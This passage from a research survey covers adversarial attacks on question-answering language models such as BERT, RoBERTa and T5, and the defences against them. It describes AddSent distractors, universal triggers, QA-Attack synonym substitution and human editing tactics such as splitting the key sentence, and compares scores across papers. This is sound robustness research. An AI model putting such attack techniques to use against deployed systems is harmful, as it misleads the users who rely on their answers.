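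Both readers scored above 82 on AddSent when they received the right sentence, so most of the remaining loss in score comes from the selector, which can choose the distractor by mistake. On the question about where Tesla moved in 1880, it correctly chooses the sentence about Prague over the one about Tadakatsu and Chicago. But because it judges sentences separately, it can miss one that another sentence depends on. In one ordinary passage, the sentence that answers the question begins "This theory states", and the theory's name is in the sentence before. The selector missed the sentence with the name, and the reader could not answer. An AddSent distractor, by contrast, restates most of the question and makes sense on its own.

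An attacker who knew about the selector could look for questions whose real answer depends on a previous sentence. Min and colleagues used only the fixed AddSent and AddOneSent sets, so their results don't show how well the selector would withstand this attack. Later defences for retrieved text use a related form of isolation, answering from each document separately.

### WordNet relations in attention

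Selection does little to help a model that cannot connect different words with related meanings. In *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wang and Jiang (2018) argue that people use general knowledge to make such connections, and that models lack it. For example, one question is about which borough has a prominent garment business. The passage mentions Brooklyn's garment industry, but a model has to know that Brooklyn is a borough to answer.

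Their Knowledge Aided Reader (KAR) is a recurrent model that takes such knowledge from WordNet. This database groups words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as "kind of" and "part of". Let S_w be the synonym sets containing a word w, and let S*_w(κ) be all the sets that a chain of at most κ links can reach from them, including S_w itself. WordNet connects w₁ to w₂ if

S*_w₁(κ) ∩ S_w₂ ≠ ∅.

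With κ = 3, this rule connects "keratin" to "parrot" through "feather" and "bird". Larger values of κ produce more connections, but more of them are useless. F1 on ordinary development questions rose from 82.8 with synonyms alone (κ = 0) to 84.9 with κ = 3, then fell to 83.8 with κ = 5. Wang and Jiang chose κ = 3, which gives each word an average of 2.2 connections.

Before KAR compares the passage with the question, it enriches each word's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of connected passage words. Then, when it compares the passage with itself, each word attends only to the passage words connected to it. Mnemonic Reader lets every passage word attend to every other, which Wang and Jiang consider unnecessary and distracting.

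KAR scored 60.1 F1 on AddSent and 72.3 on AddOneSent, above the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader on both even though it doesn't use ELMo. To measure what the knowledge contributed, Wang and Jiang replaced the two attention layers with ordinary ones from earlier models. F1 fell by 7.8 points on AddSent, 9.1 on AddOneSent and 4.2 on the ordinary development set. The new layers therefore improved ordinary accuracy too, but they helped more under attack. This comparison removes both the WordNet information and the restriction on attention, so it doesn't show which made the model more robust. Restricting attention to a few words might help even if the words were chosen some other way.

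Wang and Jiang also retrained KAR and two competing models on between 20% and 80% of the SQuAD training questions. KAR did better on both ordinary and adversarial questions at each size, so its lead does not depend on having more training questions. However, KAR relies on a hand-compiled dictionary, and using it in a language without a comparable one would require a substitute.

KAR uses WordNet, which is also where AddSent gets its antonyms, but this probably gives KAR only a limited advantage. KAR records where connected words are but not how they are related, so it does not directly mark opposites. Antonyms were also much rarer than changed names among the BiDAF failures that Jia and Liang checked. Wang and Jiang did not test KAR on other kinds of distractor or against live attackers.

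### Matching the question piece by piece

A model that gives little weight to the names in a question has trouble with distractors that change those names. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) measures attribution, the influence of each question word on a model's answer, and applies it to 100 AddSent examples. In one type of successful attack, the distractor changed a content word that had little or no attribution, such as "Super" in "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?" In another type, the question had a content word that did not occur in the passage. Attacks failed when the distractor lacked a word with high attribution.

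Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, therefore require the model to find a counterpart for each part of the question. Their method has four steps:

1. A program splits the question and passage into predicates, which are mostly verbs, and their arguments, such as who acted and when. Each piece becomes a node in a graph. Links connect predicates to their arguments, and different mentions of the same thing to one another, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game".
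2. BERT reads both texts and produces a vector for each node. The score for matching a question node q with a passage node c is the dot product S(q, c) = q · c.
3. A search matches every question node with a passage node so as to maximize the sum of the scores. Neighbouring question nodes must match passage nodes no more than three steps apart, which discourages the model from combining unrelated sentences.
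4. The passage node matched with the question word ("who", "when" and so on) shows where the answer is. An ordinary BERT model then extracts the answer from that node's sentence.

SQuAD doesn't say which pieces should match, so Chen and Durrett built reference alignments from word overlap, starting from the known answer. If f(a) is the total score of alignment a and a* is the reference alignment, the training loss for one example is

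max(0, max_a [f(a) + Ham(a, a*)] − f(a*)),

where Ham counts the question nodes that a and a* match differently. The loss is zero only if the reference alignment beats each alternative by at least one point per mismatched node.

The quarterback question shows how the method can expose a distractor. The pieces below are simplified and the scores are invented.

| Question piece | Match in the distractor | Score | Match in the Elway sentence | Score |
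|---|---|---|---|---|
| what quarterback | Quarterback Jeff Dean | 12 | John Elway | 7 |
| was | had | 10 | led | 5 |
| 38 | jersey number 37 | 7 | at age 38 | 8 |
| Super Bowl XXXIII | Champ Bowl XXXIV | 2 | Super Bowl XXXIII | 10 |
| Total | | 31 | | 30 |

The distractor wins on the total, because "quarterback" and the verb match so well. But it contains no good match for "Super Bowl XXXIII". Chen and Durrett detect such a weak link with the worst alignment gap,

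g = max over matched pairs of (S_max − S(q, c)),

where S_max is the highest score of any possible pair for the question. (Their formula prints a minimum, but the name and their explanation call for the maximum.) Here S_max is 12, so the distractor's gap is 12 − 2 = 10. With a threshold of 8, the model would reject "Jeff Dean". It would then give no answer, even though the gap for the Elway sentence is only 7.

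A stricter rule, applied during the search, lets a question piece that contains a name match only passage pieces with exactly the same name. That rules out "Champ Bowl XXXIV", so the search could go on to find Elway. In a real case that Chen and Durrett analyse, a confident match between verbs left "Luther's 95 Theses" with nothing to match but "Jeff Dean". That pair scored far lower than the others, so a score threshold could detect it.

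Chen and Durrett compared alignment with an ordinary BERT model of the same size, trained on the same SQuAD questions. They reported results on the altered passages separately because the adversarial sets also include some unaltered ones. Neither row uses the threshold or the name rule.

| F1 | SQuAD | AddSent | AddSent, altered only | AddOneSent | AddOneSent, altered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
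| BERT | 87.8 | 61.8 | 39.2 | 70.4 | 52.6 |
| Sub-part alignment | 84.7 | 65.8 | 47.1 | 72.8 | 60.1 |

Alignment is the cleanest test of structure among these designs. It scored 7.9 points higher than BERT on altered AddSent passages and 3.1 points lower on ordinary ones. These figures include questions that the program could not split properly, which the system leaves to ordinary BERT. On the questions it could split, alignment scored 50.5 on altered AddSent passages, while a version that matched each piece independently scored 46.8, so most of the gain over BERT did not require the joint search.

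The benefit also extends beyond AddSent. Universal triggers are short, ungrammatical strings, found by a gradient-based search, that push a model towards a chosen answer in almost any passage. They lowered BERT's score by 8.3 to 16.8 points, depending on the question type, and the alignment model's by 2.0 to 5.6. But the triggers came from an existing set, and a search aimed at the alignment model might find stronger ones. On four datasets from other sources, alignment raised scores by 13.1 points on textbook questions and by one or two points on two other sets, and lowered them by 0.4 on news articles.

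Rejecting weak matches raises accuracy further but means the model answers fewer questions. With the name rule, F1 on adversarial questions rose from 62.8 to 71.4, but the model answered only 60% of them. Rejecting answers by their worst alignment gap gave an even higher score at the same coverage, and it also works for questions without names. BERT's own confidence worked poorly for rejecting answers because many of its most confident answers were wrong. Chen and Durrett suggest that BERT may be most confident when a distractor closely resembles the question.

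Chen and Durrett devised the name rule after examining AddSent and AddOneSent, so its success on those attacks is weaker evidence than the results on triggers. They also found that the model matches noun phrases well but verbs badly. An attacker could therefore keep every name from the question and change only what happened, which would satisfy the name rule and perhaps the threshold. Chen and Durrett tested only on fixed datasets, so their results don't show how the model would handle live attacks of this kind.

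### Pretraining and size

Chen and Durrett gave both models the same pretrained network. To measure what pretraining itself contributes, a comparison has to keep the structure fixed, and Salant and Berant (2017), in *Contextualized Word Representations for Reading Comprehension*, came close to doing so before BERT. They started from RaSoR, a recurrent model that scores candidate answer spans, and changed the word vectors it receives. Each new vector is

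w′ = g ⊙ w + (1 − g) ⊙ z,

where w is the word's fixed vector, z depends on the surrounding text, and the gate g sets the balance between them for each component of the vector. In one version, a network trained only on SQuAD supplies the context. Another version adds information from a language model pretrained on about a billion words.

| RaSoR (F1) | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
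| Original | 78.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| With context learned from SQuAD | 82.5 | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| With the pretrained language model as well | 84.0 | 47.0 | 57.0 |

Pretraining added 2.5 points on AddSent, half as much as the layer that learned context from SQuAD alone. The final model had no self-alignment layer but performed about as well as the original Mnemonic Reader, which is further reason to doubt that self-alignment is essential.

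BERT made pretraining the main part of the model. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) compared the larger BERT, trained on ordinary SQuAD, with the strongest recurrent models. The ordinary SQuAD scores below are all from the development set, which also supplied the AddSent questions.

| F1 | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
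| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.3 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| KAR | 84.9 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |

BERT scored 6.5 points higher than KAR on ordinary questions but only 0.9 higher on AddSent, and it scored 1.2 lower on AddOneSent. Its score dropped 30.4 points under AddSent, compared with 24.8 for KAR. BERT's pretraining therefore improved ordinary reading much more than resistance to distractors, at least compared with the best recurrent design. AddSent scores rose from 34.3 for BiDAF in 2017 to 61.0 for BERT, but KAR had already achieved nearly all of that gain without a pretrained language model.

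Small score differences between papers mean little. The smaller BERT scored 61.8 on AddSent in Chen and Durrett's tests and 65.7 in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023), both higher than the larger BERT's score in Yang and colleagues' tests. Training details can explain some of this, and so can scoring, since a paper may average over the versions of an AddSent question or count only the worst result. The structural gains of four to eight points are therefore credible mainly because each was measured within one paper.

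Later pretrained models improved by much more than that. In the 2023 paper, the large version of DeBERTa, a transformer with a modified attention mechanism, scored 86.5 on AddSent before adversarial training, 20.8 points above the smaller BERT. DeBERTa differs from BERT in size, pretraining and attention, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. The two ELECTRA models in Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's 2026 preprint show the effect of size more clearly because they share a pretraining task. After training on SQuAD alone, the larger one scored 14.9 EM points higher on AddSent and 7.3 points higher on ordinary questions.

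Size and better pretraining thus appear to have helped more against AddSent than any of the special structures. Chen and Durrett used only the smaller BERT, so it is unclear whether alignment would still help a model as strong as DeBERTa. People did attack BERT live, along with BiDAF and RoBERTa, in the 2020 study "Beat the AI".

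## Gradient-based adversarial training and bias-removing losses, 2019 to 2021

Researchers also tried changing the training loss while leaving the dataset and the network largely unchanged. One approach computes a harmful change to each input during training and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. Another reduces how much the model learns from questions that a known shortcut already answers. Neither approach needs AddSent distractors in the training data.

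### The cost of generating text attacks

Adversarial training on images can generate new attacks at every step because pixels can be made slightly brighter or darker, and the gradient of the loss shows which changes increase the loss. A word such as "Prague" cannot be changed by a tiny amount, so an attacker has to try other words and run the model on each result. In a passage of 120 words with ten possible substitutes for each, there are 1,200 ways to change one word and 714,000 ways to change two.

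Clever searches try far fewer combinations but are still slow. *Deceiving question-answering models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) timed seven attacks on SQuAD passages. The fastest, the paper's own QA-Attack, took 10.6 seconds per example. At that rate, attacking each of the 87,600 training questions once would take almost eleven days, and the model would have changed long before the search finished.

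### Perturbing word vectors

A network first turns each word into a vector, or embedding, usually of several hundred numbers. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) avoided the search by changing these numbers, which can vary by any amount, instead of the words.

Let x be the vectors of all the words in the input, y the correct answer, f_θ the model with weights θ, and L the loss. Adversarial training then has the objective

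min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss that a small shift δ, of length at most ε, can cause when added to x. E averages this loss over the training examples, and the outer minimum means choosing the weights that make the average as low as possible.

Finding the exact worst shift in a neural network is impractical, but a first-order approximation is cheap. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, then for small shifts

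L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ.

Among shifts δ of length ε, the dot product g · δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The best single step is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖.

If an input has two numbers, the gradient is (3, 4) and the radius is 1, then the gradient has length √(9 + 16) = 5 and the step is (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8). To first order, this step raises the loss by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A step of the same length in the direction (1, 0) raises it by only 3, and the step (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to the gradient, does not raise it.

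In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so training with random noise is much weaker than adversarial training. In Miyato and colleagues' tests on movie reviews, every version of adversarial training did better than every version with random noise.

The one-step method needs only one extra gradient computation per batch. The loss is not linear, so the approximation gets worse as the ball grows. Projected gradient descent is more accurate. It takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves δ back to the edge of the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

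The model could also make the training ineffective by learning word vectors so long that a shift of fixed length would be insignificant. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalizing the vectors.

### BERT, RoBERTa and PQAT

In 2019, Yang and colleagues applied the one-step method to BERT. They minimized the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the shifted input. The shift was 1% as long as the input vector. They also used virtual adversarial training, which looks for the shift that most changes the model's predicted probabilities and then trains the model to keep those probabilities stable. Virtual adversarial training does not need correct answers, so they could add SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions as unlabelled text.

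The one-step method alone raised F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions from 88.7 to 90.2 for the smaller BERT and from 91.4 to 92.2 for the larger one. Combining the two methods raised the larger model's F1 to 92.4. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese school students, adversarial training raised the accuracy of both models by 1.9 points.

Yang and colleagues suspected that shifting the vectors helps most with rare words, whose vectors get little training. On SQuAD 2.0, the method raised F1 by 2.2 points on the examples with the highest share of rare words and by 0.9 on those with the lowest.

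Two years later, much the same group adapted the method to reading comprehension in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021). They point out that the standard method shifts each occurrence of a word independently. In their example, a geology passage uses the word "rock" several times, and the question asks what an igneous rock crystallizes from. The word has the same meaning throughout, but in the question it helps define what to look for, while in the passage it helps locate it.

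Their method, PQAT, keeps two tables of shifts, P for passages and Q for questions, with one entry per vocabulary word in each. If the word w has the vector x_w, the model receives

x_w + P_w in the passage, and x_w + Q_w in the question.

PQAT keeps one table of shifts to the word vectors in the passage and another for those in the question. Every "rock" in the passage therefore shifts by the same amount, and every "rock" in the question by another. PQAT takes two gradient steps per batch, updating both tables to raise the loss. The tables are called "virtual" embeddings because they contain only shifts, not word vectors. PQAT discards them after training, so they don't make the finished model larger or slower.

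The 2019 experiments used the larger BERT and the 2021 experiments the smaller RoBERTa. None of these models had trained on distractors.

| F1 | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| BERT, both 2019 methods | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa, standard adversarial training | 92.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa, PQAT | 92.3 | 64.7 | 73.6 |

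Yang and colleagues (2021) write that standard adversarial training adds about 5 points on the adversarial sets and that PQAT adds about 1 more. In their reported scores, standard adversarial training adds 3.5 and 3.8 points, and PQAT adds a further 1.5 and 1.0. The 5-point figure is closer to PQAT's total gains of 5.0 and 4.8 points.

In 2019, Yang and colleagues attributed the higher AddSent score largely to better performance on ordinary questions. They concluded that adversarial training improves generalization but is not designed to defend against examples built with human knowledge. The sizes of the gains support this. Together, the two 2019 methods closed about 12% of the gap between BERT's score and a perfect score on ordinary questions, but only 6% of the gap on AddSent.

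The 2021 results are somewhat better, since PQAT reduced the shortfall by 9% on ordinary questions and by 12% on AddSent. However, RoBERTa trained with PQAT still scored 27.6 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary questions.

### What the small ball leaves out

AddSent appends a sentence to the passage, which adds new vectors to the input. Gradient-based adversarial training only perturbs the existing vectors, so the ε-ball does not contain a passage with an extra sentence, however large ε is.

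A paraphrase is usually outside the ball too, because it can change the number and order of the words. Even replacing one word with a synonym may require too large a shift. Suppose an input has 400 words and each word's vector has length 1. The whole input then has length √400 = 20, and a shift of 1% has length 0.2. Two words with a cosine similarity of 0.8, which is fairly high, are √(2 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63 apart. A shift of 0.2 could not turn one word into the other even if it were applied entirely to that word, and normally it is spread over the whole input.

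Enlarging the ball creates another problem, because words with opposite meanings can have nearby vectors. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was one of the ten nearest neighbours of "good". A ball large enough to include synonyms could also include antonyms. The model would then learn to keep its answer when the meaning changes, which is the overstability that AddSent exploits.

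Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as regularization, a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They never claimed that it would stop an attacker, because a shifted vector usually corresponds to no word, and an attacker who can only submit text cannot enter it.

### Turning the vectors back into words

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, used gradients to produce actual text. Their method repeats three steps:

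1. Insert ten artificial vectors between two sentences of a passage. Each is a weighted mix of real word vectors, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model tends to choose an answer inside the insertion and loses confidence in the right one.
2. At each of the ten positions, pick the word with the largest weight. This turns the insertion into text.
3. Add the altered passages to the training data and retrain the model. Then attack the retrained model in the same way.

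For variety, the method randomly makes some insertions similar to the question or the answer sentence and others dissimilar. Generating text takes a lot of computation even with gradients, and the first step could take 200 updates per batch. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked only 5% of the training examples in each round, used a vocabulary of at most 200 words, and ran at most five rounds.

They compared these generated texts with those from AddSentDiverse, Wang and Bansal's program for generating varied distractors. They tested AddSent, AddAny and two attacks of their own. One inserts a copy of the answer sentence with the answer removed, and the other inserts a statement that some wrong answer is not the answer. The scores below are for the smaller BERT.

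| Training data (F1) | SQuAD | AddSent | AddAny | Answer removed | Negated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 88.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| With generated texts | 87.9 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| With both | 87.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

Training on the generated texts raised F1 by 35.7 points on AddAny but only 7.3 on AddSent. The larger gain on AddAny is unsurprising, because both the generated texts and AddAny's distractors are gibberish. One text aimed at QANet, another reading model, begins "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think". The seven-point gain on negated wrong answers is better evidence of general robustness, since the method has no step for writing negated statements.

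AddSentDiverse was far more effective on AddSent, with a gain of 30.5 points. Its rules, written by people who had studied the attack, produced grammatical sentences that closely resembled the question, while the gradient search mostly found strings that no person would write. Training on both gave the highest score on all four attacks, so the texts from the gradient search seem to cover some weaknesses that the rules miss.

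### Training against a known shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, try to stop a model from learning to match words, the shortcut that AddSent exploits. They call such shortcuts biases.

They first train a small model that can use only the shortcut. For SQuAD, it scores each sentence by its word overlap with the question, giving more weight to rare words, and assigns the same score to every word in the sentence. Then they freeze it and train the main model in an ensemble with it. If p_j is the main model's probability for answer j and b_j is the shortcut model's, the simplest combination is

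p̂_j = p_j b_j / Σ_k p_k b_k.

Clark and colleagues compute the training loss from p̂ but update only the main model. At test time, they drop the shortcut model and use the main model alone.

This changes what the main model learns. Suppose there are two possible answers, A is correct, and the main model has no preference yet. The loss is −ln p̂_A.

| | Shortcut model (A, B) | Main model (A, B) | Combined (A, B) | Loss |
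|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut finds A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Shortcut finds B | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 2.30 |

Without the shortcut model, the loss would be 0.69 in both cases, and both examples would influence the main model equally. With it, the gradient on the main model's score for A has size 1 − p̂_A, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The main model therefore learns little from questions that word overlap can answer and a lot from those where word overlap favors the wrong answer. To raise the combined probability of A to 0.9 in the second case, the main model has to give A a probability of about 0.988, which requires evidence other than word overlap.

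The product can also overcorrect. Clark and colleagues built an artificial three-label task in which the main model could detect when the shortcut was unreliable. The main model learned to offset the shortcut's prediction. On test examples with a random cue, it gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, instead of the 33% expected of an unbiased model.

A more flexible version replaces b_j with b_j^g, where the main model learns a weight g for each example. At g = 0, the shortcut model has no effect and the main model trains as usual. This nearly happened on SQuAD, where g averaged 0.13. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the shortcut model's contribution from becoming uniform, and the average rose to 5.16. They tested all versions with an updated BiDAF trained on ordinary SQuAD.

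| F1 | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6 | 42.5 | 53.9 |
| Simple product | 78.6 | 47.2 | 57.7 |
| Learned weight | 80.4 | 42.3 | 53.5 |
| Learned weight with penalty | 75.9 | 51.8 | 60.7 |

The best version gained 9.3 points on AddSent and lost 4.7 on ordinary questions. Some loss is expected, because word overlap helps on ordinary SQuAD. The ensemble also has less to learn from, since questions the shortcut model answers correctly contribute little to training.

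The gain of 9.3 points is probably overstated, because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test set. They call this an important caveat and explain that they had no suitable development set. The simple product needs no such tuning, so its gain of 4.6 points is more trustworthy.

The shortcut model used for these scores also relied on knowledge of the attack. It ignores numbers and pronouns because AddSent's distractors never share those with the question. With a shortcut model that counted all words, the gains fell to 5.8 points for the best version and 1.9 for the simple product.

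A more basic objection is that someone has to identify the shortcut before training. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from the training set of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and tested on place questions only. The learned weight with the penalty raised EM from 41.2 to 47.8. But they needed a different shortcut model, whose only input was whether each passage word belonged to the name of a person, a place or something else. Neither experiment gives evidence that removing one shortcut protects against another, and an attacker can look for shortcuts the designers missed.

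Clark and colleagues reply in part that such a method lets researchers keep using existing datasets and update their models as they discover new biases. This answers the worry about cost better than the worry about unknown attacks, for which they suggest only that future work should learn to detect biases automatically.

### Word substitution

Replacing words with synonyms tests for oversensitivity, whereas AddSent exploits the opposite fault. Synonym replacement is also more like embedding perturbation than adding a sentence is, because the passage keeps its length and only some of the vectors change. Yang and colleagues did not test their models against synonym replacement in either paper.

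QA-Attack, the 2025 method of Li and colleagues, shows how one works. It ranks the words of a passage by adding two scores. One is the attention that a question answering network pays to the word. The other is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer a when the word c_i is missing from the passage C:

I_i = log P(a | q, C) − log P(a | q, C without c_i).

QA-Attack then selects the five highest-ranked words, masks each in turn, and uses BERT to generate two replacements for it that fit the context. Of the altered passages that change the answer, it keeps the one that most affects the model's output scores.

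The attack hurt newer models about as much as BERT. Li and colleagues tested T5, a pretrained transformer that writes its answer word by word, and LongT5, a version for long texts. On SQuAD, F1 fell from 88.9 to 4.7 for T5, from 89.5 to 7.4 for LongT5 and from 88.5 to 6.4 for the smaller BERT. Size helped only slightly. Under attack, a BERT with 24 layers scored 7.2 and one with two layers scored 5.7. Li and colleagues did not test any current large language model.

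These scores are hard to take at face value. For BERT, Li and colleagues report an EM of 13.3 but an F1 of only 6.4. An exact match always earns full F1, so average F1 cannot be lower than EM under the standard measures, and their scoring must differ in some way.

It is also unclear how many of the altered passages are valid. Nobody checked whether a human reader would still give the original answer, and BERT proposes words that fit a gap but may not be synonyms of the original word. Li and colleagues note that, for yes-or-no questions, changing "always" to "sometimes" can reverse the correct answer. Their published algorithm also does not exclude the words of the answer from replacement. Removing one of those words is likely to lower the answer's probability sharply, so the attack may often replace part of the answer itself, leaving the model unable to copy it from the passage.

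Defences were only partly effective. T5's exact match (EM) score under attack was 5.7 without a defence. Replacing rare words with more common synonyms raised it to 21.0, and training with randomly masked words raised it to 30.3.

Li and colleagues also retrained T5 on a mixture of ordinary and attacked examples. Its F1 under attack rose with the share of attacked examples, up to 40%, the highest share tested. Accuracy on ordinary questions improved slightly while that share was below 30%, then declined. Retraining therefore gives some resistance to word substitution. Invalid examples would distort this result too, though, because a model can score better by learning to return an answer that the altered passage no longer supports.

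## People as attackers, 2018 to 2020

AddSent and the other attacks described so far follow fixed procedures, but a person can look at a model's answer, guess what led to it and try something else. Between 2018 and 2020, three research groups gave people live access to question answering models and recorded which attacks worked. People wrote new questions in two of the studies and edited the passage in the third.

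### Quiz writers who could see the model's evidence

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited writers from Quizbowl, a trivia competition for school and university teams. Unlike reading comprehension, Quizbowl has no passage. Each question is a paragraph of clues about one person, work or thing, and the clues get easier towards the end. Players may interrupt, or "buzz", as soon as they know the answer. The writers tried to write questions that people could still answer but a model would get wrong, or at least answer late.

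Each writer faced one of two models. The first was an information retrieval system, which looks for stored text that shares words with the question. The second was a recurrent network trained on about 110,000 Quizbowl questions to choose among some 25,000 answers.

As the writer typed, the interface kept updating the model's top five guesses and showed where in the question its first guess became correct. It also highlighted the words that mattered most to the guess. For the retrieval system, these were the words that matched stored text. For the network, Wallace and colleagues estimated how far the score of the answer would fall if a word disappeared. If f is that score and v_i is the vector of the i-th word, the word's importance is

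(∂f/∂v_i) · v_i.

This is the same first-order approximation that gradient-based adversarial training uses, applied to the shift that turns a word's vector into zero.

In one example of how a writer might use the display, the writer picks Johannes Brahms as the answer and begins with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms some pieces of music. The system buzzes in with the correct answer before the sentence ends. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the system guesses Chopin. A later clue, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", lets the system answer correctly again. The writer translates the title into German, and the system gets the answer wrong.

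The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them against the retrieval system and 406 against the network. Wallace and colleagues then read 60 of these and 60 ordinary championship questions to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, so these were no harder for people.

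The adversarial questions were much harder for models. In the first round, when all writers attacked the retrieval system, Wallace and colleagues also tested a simple network that averages a question's word vectors. It answered 54.1% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 32.4% of the adversarial ones. A stronger system by the company Studio Ousia had beaten a team of human experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions. On forty questions written to attack the retrieval system, it lost 300 to 30 to a team of comparable strength.

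The attacks transferred better in one direction than the other. Questions written against the retrieval system hurt every model that Wallace and colleagues tested, while those written against the recurrent network hurt the neural models but had little effect on the retrieval system. The names in the questions may explain this. In ordinary questions, 46% of the names also occurred in training questions with the same answer, compared with 44% in questions against the network and 35% in questions against the retrieval system. Writers had to remove names to defeat the retrieval system, which matches specific words, and the neural networks evidently relied on those names too. Writers could often defeat the recurrent network just by changing the phrasing or adding an unfamiliar clue. For instance, the network recognized Tiananmen Square from a clue about the "World Economic Herald" until a writer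 added one about "the history of shaving".

The results of a live attack depend heavily on which model people attack. Some of the weaknesses they find are specific to that model, even when the questions are fair.

Wallace and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 questions by what made them difficult. One question could belong to several types.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | "self-inflicted method of death" instead of "taking of one's own life" |
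| New clue | 26% | A critic's remark on the price of eggs in a play |
| Several steps of reasoning | 25% | The man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech |
| Combination of known clues | 15% | The man who died at the Battle of the Thames |
| Misleading answer type | 7% | A clue about a film appearance, when the answer is a president |
| Logic or calculation | 5% | The number of Spartans at Thermopylae plus 150 |

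Programs of the time handled paraphrase, the most common type, badly. Wallace and colleagues ran a neural paraphrasing program on the shortest sentence of each question and checked 200 of the results. Only six kept all the original information. One sentence asked for Percy Shelley's elegy on the death of John Keats, and the program changed it to an elegy on the death of Percy Shelley.

The results apply only partly to reading comprehension. A quarter of the sample contained clues the models had never seen, and such clues test knowledge more than reading.

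### Editing the passage while the question stays fixed

In *Human Adversarial QA* (2020), Rahurkar, Olson and Tadepalli took ten SQuAD passages on different topics, each with one question that BERT answered correctly. Fifteen people with a background in deep learning then rewrote the passages to make BERT fail. The questions stayed the same, and the correct answer had to remain in the passage.

Participants had four minutes per passage. They could edit any words or sentences, press a button to see BERT's new answer, and repeat this as often as they liked. They could also submit several successful versions. The display showed only BERT's answer, without the word highlights that the quiz writers had.

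On average, 36.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 10% on the hardest passage to 64% on the easiest. The ten passages' rates average 37.5%, so the 36.2% is probably an average over participants. A participant could fail several times on a passage and still beat BERT within the four minutes, so the chance of eventually succeeding was higher than the success rate per attempt.

Rahurkar and colleagues sorted the successful edits into eleven types. The key sentence is the one that contains the answer.

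| Edit | Successful uses |
|---|---|
| Split the key sentence into two or more | 24 |
| Add a distractor sentence | 19 |
| Reorder the sentences | 15 |
| Paraphrase the key sentence | 15 |
| Delete other sentences | 13 |
| Replace words in the key sentence with synonyms | 10 |
| Lengthen the key sentence with a phrase such as "In reality" | 6 |
| Misspell words | 6 |
| Merge the key sentence with another | 4 |
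| Make references ambiguous | 4 |
| Insert meaningless characters | 2 |

These are counts of successes, so they partly reflect how often people tried each edit. Paraphrasing was the most popular edit but not the most successful. Participants also combined edits, and one altered passage can count under more than one type. Rahurkar and colleagues report that combinations worked best.

One such combination targeted the question "How are chloroplasts similar to mitochondria?" In Stanford's online copy of SQuAD, the original key sentence begins "Chloroplasts, like mitochondria, contain their own DNA", and the answer is "contain their own DNA". A participant split this sentence in two and moved the parts away from each other, and BERT gave a wrong answer. A human reader can still combine the two facts, but the split removes the best match for a model that looks for one sentence with all the question's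 main words.

Word matching cannot be the whole explanation, though. BERT also failed when the sentence read "Chloroplasts contain their own DNA, as do mitochondria", which keeps both nouns and the answer together and changes little except their order. BERT may have learned to rely on the comparison coming before the answer, but the study did not test this.

Some other edits were even smaller. In one passage, changing "his father had originally wanted" to "his dad had actually envisioned" was enough to cause a wrong answer. In another, BERT answered wrongly after a participant deleted every sentence except the key one, so BERT had been relying on text that a reader would not need.

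Participants also discovered distractors independently. One wrote "XYZ didn't reign over the Ottoman empire when it was at its most powerful". Unlike AddSent's distractors, this sentence contains an added "not" and comes at the start of the passage.

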